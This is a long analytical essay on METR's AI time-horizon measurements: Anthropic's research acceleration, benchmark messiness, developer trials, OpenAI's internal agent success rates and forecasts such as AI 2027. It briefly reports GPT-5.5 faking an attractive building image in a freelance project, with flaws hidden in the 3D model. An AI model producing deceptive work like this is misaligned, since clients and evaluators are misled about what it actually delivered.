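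In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight, and they are consistent with the company as a whole being only twice as productive. Suppose a project takes six weeks of coding and six weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI does the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes six and a half weeks instead of twelve, which is less than twice as fast.

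Measures of output have the same difficulty. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called a fourfold gain very unlikely. It defined such a gain as AI being worth as much to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking.

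Imas and Garicano offer a competing explanation, which is that spending and other inputs grew faster. As Naam notes, this leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Their explanation also overlaps with METR's, because when Anthropic spends more on computing power to run its own agents, an economist can count that as a larger input and METR can count it as AI use. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how much progress Anthropic would have made by spending the same money on staff and ordinary experiments, and no public data show that.

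### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

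The redactions also limit what public debate can settle. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic had left unredacted. He may well be right, and METR says the hidden evidence strengthened its confidence. But METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust its judgement on the point in dispute. The index alone supports an acceleration at Anthropic more firmly than it supports a doubling.

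The doubling matters because Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). In the private version, quoted by Brinsa, the company was less certain, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

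METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had crossed it. Mowshowitz agreed that the pace had roughly doubled and was surprised mainly that others were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong.

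METR's 80 percent figure implies that AI is responsible for a factor closer to 1.7, not the full doubling since 2025. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic nevertheless says in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it has crossed its own threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expects of its next models.

### Many benchmarks with shared weaknesses

Epoch AI launched the ECI partly so that analyses would no longer depend on a single benchmark. The index does reduce the effect of unrelated faults in individual benchmarks, such as a broken scoring script or a leaked answer key. If 41 equally weighted benchmarks each misstated the growth rate by 30 percent, in random directions, their average would typically be off by only about 5 percent.

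Combining benchmarks doesn't cancel out errors that they all share. Adding more tests of easily checked tasks can't show whether other work is improving as fast. METR names this as a limit of Anthropic's index, and it means the index could exaggerate the real gain. The index could also miss progress. METR notes that models' mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

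Combining benchmarks also hides which abilities are improving. Two models can reach the same score when one is strong at coding and the other at mathematics, and the choice of benchmarks determines how much each strength counts. Anthropic's index is broad, but it is harder to audit than METR's chart because it relies on benchmarks that the company chose and outsiders mostly can't inspect.

The ECI is useful as a second measurement of the growth since 2024 because most of its data come from tests that METR didn't write. Converting its points into hours by the five-point rule removes this advantage, so a forecaster who cites both METR's chart and the resulting horizon counts some of the same evidence twice.

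## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

METR has said from the start that it is unclear how progress on its tests translates into real-world impact. When it announced its chart in March 2025, METR noted that AI systems couldn't reliably do even remote executive assistance, a fairly low-skilled computer job. Witkin quotes a list by METR's researchers of five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones.

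A program scores every task, so answers must fit a set format and seldom call for value judgements. The agent has nobody to coordinate with or compete against. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. The environment changes only when the agent changes it, whereas a real programmer's colleague may alter the code halfway through a job.

Lee, writing in Understanding AI, considers this a deeper challenge than the shortage of hard tasks. METR can fix the shortage by writing more tasks, but they will still resemble each other if all of them are well defined, self-contained and easy to check.

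### Success on messier tasks

METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors. It scored each task that takes people at least a minute, giving one point for every factor that applied. The average score was about 3, and no task scored more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Models succeeded less often on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict. Witkin points out that no model's success rate exceeded 30 percent on the messier half. Because METR itself regards these tasks as closer to real work, he thinks there is a strong case for treating this result as METR's main finding. He argues that the benchmark would never have had the same impact if METR had publicized this result instead.

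The 30 percent figure comes from models from before the spring of 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. The rate of improvement matters more for the exponential claim. METR found that success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the less messy half, with no sign of a plateau. Messiness therefore lowered success rates without visibly slowing their improvement, at least among tasks that were only moderately messy.

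To see how much this limit matters, suppose messiness divides the odds of success by ten at every task length. On METR's tasks, doubling the length divides the odds by about 1.8, so a tenfold drop in the odds would make the horizon 15 times shorter. Messy work would then be 3.9 doublings behind, or 14 months at one doubling every 3.6 months.

But long projects usually involve more people, more changes and more chances of a serious mistake. If the penalty for messiness were tenfold for a day's work and a hundredfold for a month's, AI would take almost twice as long to progress from day-long to month-long tasks on messy work as on tidy work. METR's comparison can't rule this out, because its messier tasks were neither very messy nor very long.

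METR's choice of tasks may also favour a finding of steady growth. Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, so its suite is unlikely to include work that nobody expects AI to manage for a decade.

### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up real programming work. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 issues from projects they had worked on for years. For each issue, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 percent.

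An online summary of METR's work, *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, mentions this slowdown alongside six years of exponential growth. The two findings are compatible because a time horizon describes what an agent completes alone, while the trial measured how fast a person works with AI's help. People who know their code very well may fix a problem faster than they can explain it to a model and correct the result.

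In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial with newer tools, and its estimates no longer showed a slowdown. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits needed an estimated 4 percent less. Both results were consistent with no effect, and the confidence interval for the returning developers ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

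METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back certain issues for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most on those issues. METR has since explored other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

During 2025, the best 50% horizon on METR's enlarged suite rose from one hour to more than five. The two trials suggest that the time developers needed with AI, relative to working without it, fell by roughly 30 percent over a similar period. The benchmark gains seem to have carried over to real work, but the improvement there was much smaller.

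### Code that passes and work that clients accept

Automatic scoring checks whether code behaves correctly in tests. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts working. In another study, METR asked maintainers to review AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting some of the original human solutions.

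The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work in response to a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor would. The result therefore measures first drafts, and some of the rejected changes may have needed only small repairs.

If maintainers rejected half of the code that passed the tests at every task length, the acceptance rate could never exceed 50%. Even an agent that passed every test would then have no 50% horizon for acceptable code. The horizon for acceptable code therefore depends heavily on whether maintainers reject a smaller share of passing code on short tasks.

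METR also saw the share of code that maintainers accepted rise more slowly than test scores, though it called this only suggestive. A slower rise in percentage points needn't mean slower proportional growth. If the pass rate doubles from 40 to 80 percent and maintainers always reject half of the passing code, acceptance also doubles, from 20 to 40 percent, though it gains half as many points.

Paid freelance work provides a test outside programming. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the Remote Labor Index contains 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept the AI's version.

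The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to this standard when the index began, and 16.1 percent eight months later. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the later score, but the evaluators could test it on only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to it. It would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the others.

This is good evidence that rapid gains aren't confined to work that code can score. It also suggests that success on other work remains low, since the best agent still fell short on five out of every six projects. The index is itself a benchmark, because someone chose the 240 projects, and a freelancer's brief is clearer than many assignments inside a company. Progress was also uneven, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 1.25 percent, behind much older systems.

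The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with AI judges. The judges ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and the flaws were visible only to someone who opened the 3D model. An AI judge that can't use professional software well will miss such flaws.

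### Tasks that need judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that code can't easily score. These tasks are relevant to automating AI research, according to Newsroom America, which relays an MIT Technology Review article. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to assess. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But models are improving at this work too. On evaluation design, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

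It isn't possible to say how fast, because the gap between those two grades isn't measured in hours. A change from one to the other could reflect a large gain in judgement or a small one that just crossed the line. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

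These results fit the explanation that training against automatic scores drives the fastest gains, but they don't establish it. Models might also do worse at designing evaluations because the task is harder for everyone. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need either a task requiring judgement that people find easy but models still get wrong, or several years of comparable scores.

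### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct evidence about real work comes from AI companies' records of their own staff. OpenAI's September 2026 report gives success rates for tasks that members of its research organization assigned to coding agents from January to July. Those members included people who built infrastructure or managed projects.

An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and nobody timed people doing the same work. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and it didn't plot points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

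Success generally rose across several ranges of task length, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a correction halfway through may save its user a lot of work, but it hasn't completed the task in METR's sense.

In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
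|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates still varied greatly with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Within these categories, agents succeeded in 72 percent of attempts to answer technical questions but only 29 percent of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

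iXBT also relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now hand over harder problems of the same length, the models have improved more than the figures suggest. If they have learned to avoid the jobs at which agents fail, the models have improved less.

Another doubt is that the AI classifier may overrate the work it assesses. The judges that overrated freelance work by a factor of two or three had to assess drawings and 3D models. A classifier of coding sessions can often see test results and error messages, so its mistakes may be smaller. But TechRadar reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If newer models make mistakes that are harder to spot, the measured growth rate is too high.

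Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, according to Naam. The chart covers a single period, so it can be evidence of the level of success at Google but not of growth.

### Naam's gap between the chart and the workplace

From these data, Naam concludes that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these figures with the horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index by the five-point rule. The prediction for OpenAI is 33 times his figure, or almost nine hours, and the prediction for Google is 41 times his figure, or a little over six hours.

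According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret the difference.

Part of the gap may come from different ways of measuring human time. METR timed people who were new to the code, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are based on such an expert, a tenfold correction would leave gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times, or about two doublings. If they are based on a newcomer, the whole gap remains.

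The benchmark figures are also uncertain, because the predictions of 6 and 9 hours come from extrapolating the five-point rule beyond Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours. Using 4 hours instead would give ratios of 15 and 27. The gap would be smaller but would remain, and the comparison would be between an older model and newer ones.

Some failures at work aren't the agent's fault. Researchers may give it ambiguous instructions or ask for something impossible, and its tools can break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

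Such failures matter most when the required success rate is high. If 15 percent of requests can't succeed whatever the agent does, it must complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If 25 percent can't succeed, no agent can reach 80 percent, however short the tasks are. METR removes broken tasks from its test, but an employer can't remove every confused request from real work.

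Even a large gap would close quickly if real-world horizons doubled as fast as METR's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at 3.6 months each. Naam recognizes this, and notes that *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between benchmark and real-world times. More importantly, he claims that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

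### Fast and slow growth in the same data

OpenAI's two ranges of task length allow a rough test of that claim. The calculation below uses METR's logistic formula and is neither OpenAI's nor Naam's. It assumes that every task's length is the geometric midpoint of its range, which is 170 minutes for tasks of two to four hours and 339 minutes for tasks of four to eight hours.

The March success rates of 23 and 13 percent correspond to odds of 0.30 and 0.15. Doubling the task length halves the odds, so β in METR's formula is 1. The odds are even at 0.30 × 170, or about 51 minutes, and 4 to 1 at a quarter of that length, or about 13 minutes.

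In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the task length now divides the odds by only 1.6, so β is 0.66. The odds are even at 170 × 0.85^(1/0.66), or about 133 minutes. For 80 percent success, the task must be shorter by a factor of 4^(1/0.66), or about 8, which gives 16 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
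| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates can be used to support a claim of either rapid or slow growth. Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and put the 80% point further below the 50% point.

Growth looks even faster with METR's slope, in which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. The odds rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. If that slope always held, horizons would have doubled every 3.9 months based on the shorter tasks, or every 3.2 months based on the longer ones, close to METR's own estimate of 3.6. The dispute over growth at OpenAI is therefore partly about how the odds of success fall as tasks get longer.

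The 80% horizons are much less secure than the 50% ones, because they lie far below the shortest task in either range. Small changes in October's success rate on the longer tasks have a surprisingly large effect:

| Success on 4–8 hour tasks in October | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 141 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 35% (reported) | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 38% | 121 minutes | 7 minutes |

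Better results on long tasks can flatten the curve and so shorten the calculated 80% horizon, as in METR's own fits. If the success rate had been 32 percent instead of 35, the 80% horizon would have doubled in about six months instead of growing slowly.

Success on shorter tasks provides a better test, since it reveals directly whether the curve has the right shape. The two curves imply these rates:

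| Task length | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 minutes | 70% | 77% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 54% | 68% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 37% | 57% |

If agents in October succeeded on, say, 90 percent of tasks that take 15 to 30 minutes, the calculated 80% horizon would be much too short. Naam's figure of 16 minutes is evidence against an error that large. He says it is higher than the figure OpenAI's data give before he adjusts for faulty requests and tools. The calculated horizon is also 16 minutes without that adjustment, so by his reading it is, if anything, slightly too long.

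Naam's claim that the 80% horizon is growing slowly thus has some support beyond the two long ranges. But faulty requests can also make that growth look slow. If a tenth of requests could never have succeeded in either month, removing them and refitting the curves gives an 80% horizon that rises from 15 minutes to 26, doubling about every nine months instead of every 19. The 50% horizon then doubles in a little over four months.

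OpenAI keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index. According to iXBT, the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the leading models since late 2024. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version than on the original.

A gain of 16.4 points a year comes to 9.6 points in seven months. By the five-point rule, the 80% horizon should therefore have grown almost fourfold between March and October. The calculation from real tasks gives 1.3-fold growth, or 1.7-fold without the impossible requests. This supports Naam's view that benchmark-based forecasts have recently predicted faster progress than real work shows at high success rates. It doesn't support a precise rate for either, and seven months of data from one company can't establish that the gap will keep widening.

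### How researchers use agents that often fail

An agent can be valuable well before it succeeds 80 percent of the time. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use reached $23,000. OpenAI's staff don't pay these prices, so the figures are a better measure of how much they use agents than of how much they value them.

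OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organization what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. These are opinions, and METR's first trial showed that people can misjudge whether AI saves them time. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark gains have brought no benefit at work.

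Running many agents helps make up for failures. iXBT reports that the combined daily running time of each researcher's agents rose from 4 hours to about 46 hours, and that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. If four agents each had an independent 46 percent chance of completing the same task, at least one would succeed 91 percent of the time. In practice, agents tend to fail on the same tasks, and a person still has to identify the correct result.

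This way of working relies on people for the abilities that METR's judgement tasks were meant to test. OpenAI's staff said they were still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Safety and post-training researchers (post-training is the later stages of a model's training) said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers had developed some solutions with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one of them credited it with important ideas.

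That division of labour may explain how agents can still fail at many ordinary research tasks even though AI has sped up model development at Anthropic, as METR concluded in the assessment that Rodriguez describes. People can choose the problems, try several agents and discard the failures. The arrangement could change quickly. One of OpenAI's pre-training specialists claimed to know better than the agents which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would stay true for long.

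## How the public, forecasters and commentators use the trend

METR wrote for people who study AI, but within about a year its chart had reached general readers. In autumn 2025, a marketing trade site reported on an argument that relied on it. MIT Technology Review tried to correct popular misreadings of the chart in February 2026. In April, a New York Times feature, which The Indian Express also ran, compared the chart with Gordon Moore's curve for computer chips and the analyst Mary Meeker's slides, which moved markets during the internet boom.

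### What each audience took from the chart

The feature describes people drawing very different conclusions from the same trend line. Techno-optimists conclude that machines will soon be able to do most of what a skilled human can do. People worried about AI safety see evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. AI companies compete for the longest horizon while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres. The Indian Express calls it perhaps "only a slight exaggeration" to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

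METR's own staff drew weaker conclusions. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, had not expected such a straight line and wasn't sure how long it would last. The reporter asked METR's researchers how likely an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, was to start in 2026. Their answers ranged from under 1 percent to around 10 percent.

Employers were harder to impress than investors. In May 2026, amid the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record alone wouldn't persuade American companies to hand control to AI.

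In policy circles, the trend spread partly through *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published a few weeks after METR's chart. Many people thus encountered the extrapolation before they saw the measurements. *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI could automate its own development and become superintelligent. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

### Schrittwieser's case for trusting the curve

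The best-known popular defence of extrapolating the chart is *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, which Julian Schrittwieser published in September 2025. He worked at Anthropic and had earlier helped build DeepMind's game-playing programs. He compared talk of an AI bubble to the reaction to COVID-19 in early 2020, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though anyone who extended the case counts could see it coming.

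He thinks people underestimate AI progress in two ways. Some see that AI still makes programming errors and conclude that it will never do the job well, forgetting that a few years earlier it couldn't program at all. Others try two successive models, notice little difference in conversation and decide that progress has stopped.

He is right about the second group. If horizons double every seven months, the horizons of two models released two months apart should differ by only about 22 percent. Few users would notice that, even though the same pace increases the horizon more than tenfold in two years.

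Schrittwieser then cited METR's chart and GDPval as evidence that progress hadn't slowed. The chart had recently gained several models with horizons above two hours. GDPval, a new OpenAI benchmark, compared AI output with professionals' work in many occupations. He praised OpenAI for publishing results in which a rival's model beat its own, according to *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, a report by the marketing site PPC Land. He concluded that a sudden stop would be extremely surprising after years of consistent improvement across many industries.

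But GDPval was only days old, so the long record of improvement came mainly from METR's chart. The evidence for "many industries" covered a much shorter period than the evidence for software.

### Two ways to misjudge an exponential

For half a century, psychologists have studied the failing that Schrittwieser describes. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiments in 1975. They showed people the start of an exponentially growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later it reaches roughly 22,000, so such an answer would be under 2,200. Explaining exponential growth to participants beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with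 growing quantities.

In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to assume that coronavirus cases grew linearly. People who were warned about this error gave higher estimates and supported social distancing more. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski suggests simple aids, such as remembering that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000. He also recommends writing predictions down, because people who fail to imagine the growth also tend to forget that they failed.

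These experiments explain why someone might underrate a trend, but they don't show that a person who doubts the trend is biased. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had a correct answer to find because the experimenters had decided that the series would continue. With AI, whether the trend will continue is in dispute. Someone who understands exponential growth can calculate the next five doublings correctly and still expect chips or electricity to run out after the third.

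The opposite error is to extend a curve past the point where its causes still hold. Marcus calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy". In his example, a baby weighing eight pounds at birth would pass a trillion pounds by age 12 if its early growth rate continued. He lists energy, computing power and cooling among the resources whose shortage could end AI's growth.

COVID-19 is an example of both errors. An outbreak of 1,000 cases that doubles every three days reaches 32,000 in about two weeks, which many people failed to foresee. At that rate, it would also infect everyone in the United States within eight weeks, which didn't happen because people changed their behaviour and some were already immune. Epidemiologists had the advantage of knowing why cases were rising and what would slow the growth. The analogy is therefore a good reason to take the next few doublings of AI time horizons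 seriously, but not to trust the next twenty.

### How his predictions turned out

Schrittwieser followed Kucharski's advice about committing to predictions. He gave three with dates.

One forecaster predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the horizon had to double about every six months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, months ahead of schedule. The prediction looks worse if "able to work" implies more than an even chance of success. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about three hours in May, and agents at OpenAI succeeded unaided on 35 percent of four- to eight-hour tasks in October. The forecaster was right about the 50% horizon, but he claimed more than that measure can show.

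One prediction was that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. It came true early on GDPval, going by OpenAI's December 2025 report that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in about 71 percent of comparisons. But on the Remote Labor Index of freelance jobs, the best agent had scored only 16 percent. The results conflict mostly because the prediction didn't specify a test.

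The prediction that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027 is still unresolved, and it is vague enough that both sides may claim to have been right.

### What experts, superforecasters and the public expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (outstanding performers in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about METR's 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians in the first two columns of figures. The last two columns show the doubling times these medians imply if each forecast is dated to the middle of its year.

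| Group | Best 80% horizon by end of 2026 | 80% success on 8-hour tasks | Implied doubling time until end of 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

In their short-term forecasts, all three groups, including the public, came close to METR's original doubling time of seven months, so they don't seem to have misunderstood exponential growth. Their mistake was to use an old rate. With METR's later estimate of 3.6 months, they would have forecast 7.6 hours.

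New results may already have overtaken the forecasts. METR published Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes three days before the survey closed. By November, GPT-6 Astra reportedly had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as with the early models METR tested, it is 7 to 10 hours, and the model has roughly reached the experts' milestone for 2030. If the ratio is closer to 11, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite, the 80% horizon is under four hours and the year-end forecasts were about right.

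The long-term forecasts are stranger, because the median expert allowed about three and a half years to go from 3.4 hours to 8, which takes little more than one doubling. Some respondents may have expected progress to slow sharply, and others may have found 2030 a natural answer to any question about a big improvement in AI. The medians also come from separate questions, so they may not reflect any single person's view. Still, the inconsistency suggests that many people extend the trend when asked about this year but rely on a general sense of the future when asked for a date.

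The groups differed less on how much AI will matter. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the average forecast for AI in 2040 was about 8.1 among experts, 7.9 among superforecasters and 7.3 among the public. Over the preceding nine months, superforecasters had raised their forecasts by 0.39 and experts by 0.20, while the public's forecast had moved by only 0.07.

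People can expect rapid progress on software tasks without predicting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens by then. The definition is demanding because the system must outperform a professional in the top 10 percent of every mainly non-physical occupation.

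The wording also makes this a forecast of what other panelists will say, and such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on an earlier one after readers objected to how it had presented the question, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

None of this directly measures whether the public thinks AI is progressing fast. When a related poll asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, about 0.6 percent named computers or advancing technology, up from about 0.4 percent. The poll measures priorities more than perceived speed, because people can believe AI is improving quickly and still worry more about prices.

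### How AI 2027 turned the trend into a date

*AI 2027* drew much of its authority from the forecasting record of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that he got it all right, then lists exceptions. The US restricted chip exports and AI beat people at the game Diplomacy in late 2022, both earlier than he had forecast. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

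The year in the title of *AI 2027* has caused confusion. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time it was published, that median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later. METR's chart supported their dates, but they had formed their views and mostly finished the story before it came out.

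*Timelines Forecast* (2025), which accompanies AI 2027, uses the trend to estimate when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends the trend in METR's 80% horizon to a length that would correspond to such a system. The model then allows for AI speeding up its own development.

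The choice of curve mattered enormously. The model started at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. In some simulations that time stayed constant, and in others each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. The forecasters also disagreed about the target, with one choosing a month and a half of work and Lifland choosing ten years. Before any speed-up from AI, the two curves give:

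| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Time if each takes 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The more cautious target adds more than two years on the constant curve but eight months on the accelerating one, because the later doublings on that curve take hardly any time.

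### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. One of the main objections was to its accelerating curve, which goes to infinity after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, and so reaches any target before then, whatever the starting horizon. If AI's initial horizon were 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would reach the ten-year target less than four months later. Even if it started at 15 nanoseconds, it would reach the target within the 45 months. Titotal argued that a model whose forecast depends so little on AI's current capability needs very good reasons for its shape, and that the authors had given weak ones.

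titotal also complained that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards, that many other curves fitted METR's points equally well, and that people were making life decisions on the strength of it.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that a bug titotal found had made the forecast about nine months too early. Fixing it, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some smaller fixes by the project itself, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30. The project paid each critic $500. It also admits that its case for faster-than-exponential growth was underdeveloped, but says it should have given that curve more weight.

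Its main argument is that growth must become faster than exponential at some point if an AI system can be better than people at tasks of every length. Such a system would by definition have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time. It also argues that later doublings should be easier, because the skills needed for a 1,000-year project and a 2,000-year one overlap more than those needed for a one-minute task and a two-minute one.

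The first argument is valid but doesn't establish when growth would speed up. It is as consistent with horizons doubling at a steady rate for another decade and only then shooting upwards as it is with a bend in 2025. The second gives a reason for a gradual bend, but not for the figure of 10 percent per doubling. METR's measurements haven't settled the matter. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in February 2025, the constant curve gives about 2 hours for April 2026 and the accelerating curve gives 2.6 hours. METR estimated 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, but on a different suite.

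The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests about whether to publish shaky models. titotal recommends plans that survive extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agree, but reply that people can't avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school must act as though AI will or won't transform legal work during their career, and a flawed explicit model can at least be corrected. The bugs support both sides. They show that the original date was much less certain than its precision implied, and critics could find them only because the forecasters had published the code.

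### Grading the scenario

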